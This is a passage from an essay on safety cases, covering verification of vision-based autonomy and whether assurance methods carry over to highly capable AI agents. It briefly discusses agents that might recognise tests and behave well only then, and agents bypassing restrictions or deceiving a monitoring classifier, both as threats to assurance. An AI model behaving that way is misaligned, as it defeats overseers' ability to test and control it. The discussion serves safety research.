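Newer work tries to test and extend these guarantees. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks a guarantee against data from a deployment setting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of what the camera would see, and describes emergency braking as a benchmark that remains open. Taxiing monitors like those of Denney and Pai can catch some broken assumptions during operation. These methods help assess how perception errors lead to unsafe movement, but they don't establish whether eight metres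 was the right limit or whether a pilot is still paying attention.

### Long's objection and highly capable AI

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that these methods carry over to advanced AI. Long is a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, so this is partly a criticism from within. Safety assurance starts with a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the designers must answer for things they can't control. The designers then specify the conditions of use, usually considering intended use and setting aside deliberate attacks.

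Long argues that trying this with a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, those of *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* reaches a related conclusion from the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It expresses doubt that strong assurances are possible for a system not designed for formal verification, or that they would arrive in time.

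Comparing a stop-sign detector with an AI agent shows why the objection has force. The detector's boundary is easy to draw, because images go in and boxes come out. If an agent writes programs, hires people and leaves notes for later copies of itself, it is unclear whether a program it wrote yesterday is part of the system or part of its environment. Testing is also harder, because a capable agent, unlike the detector, might recognise a test and behave well only then. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the testing itself makes the behaviour unrepresentative.

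A safety engineer could answer that the boundary can follow what the agent has permission to do, such as which files it can change and which messages it can send, rather than the limits of its mind. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing a large AI system into subsystems, such as an agent and a classifier that monitors its output. Developers first assess what each subsystem could do alone, then how they could interact to cause harm. This works as long as the restrictions hold, and the more capable the agent is, the more evidence developers need that it can't bypass them or deceive its monitor.

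The engineer could also treat the unsolved problems as undeveloped claims and give them to researchers. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute doing this: it divides broad safety claims into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example, for an AI agent trained through debate. Its case needs four claims:

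1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment context can tolerate some errors.

The fourth would be familiar to any engineer working on the stop-sign car. The second and third depend on unfinished research, and the sketch lists the open problems. This answers the charge that engineers don't know where to begin, but much of Long's point still holds, because identifying the missing science in a safety case doesn't supply it.

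An unfinished safety case is a reason not to deploy a system, but it prevents deployment only if the people in charge accept that reason. Uber knew that its software made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and trained its operators to expect them, but it kept testing.
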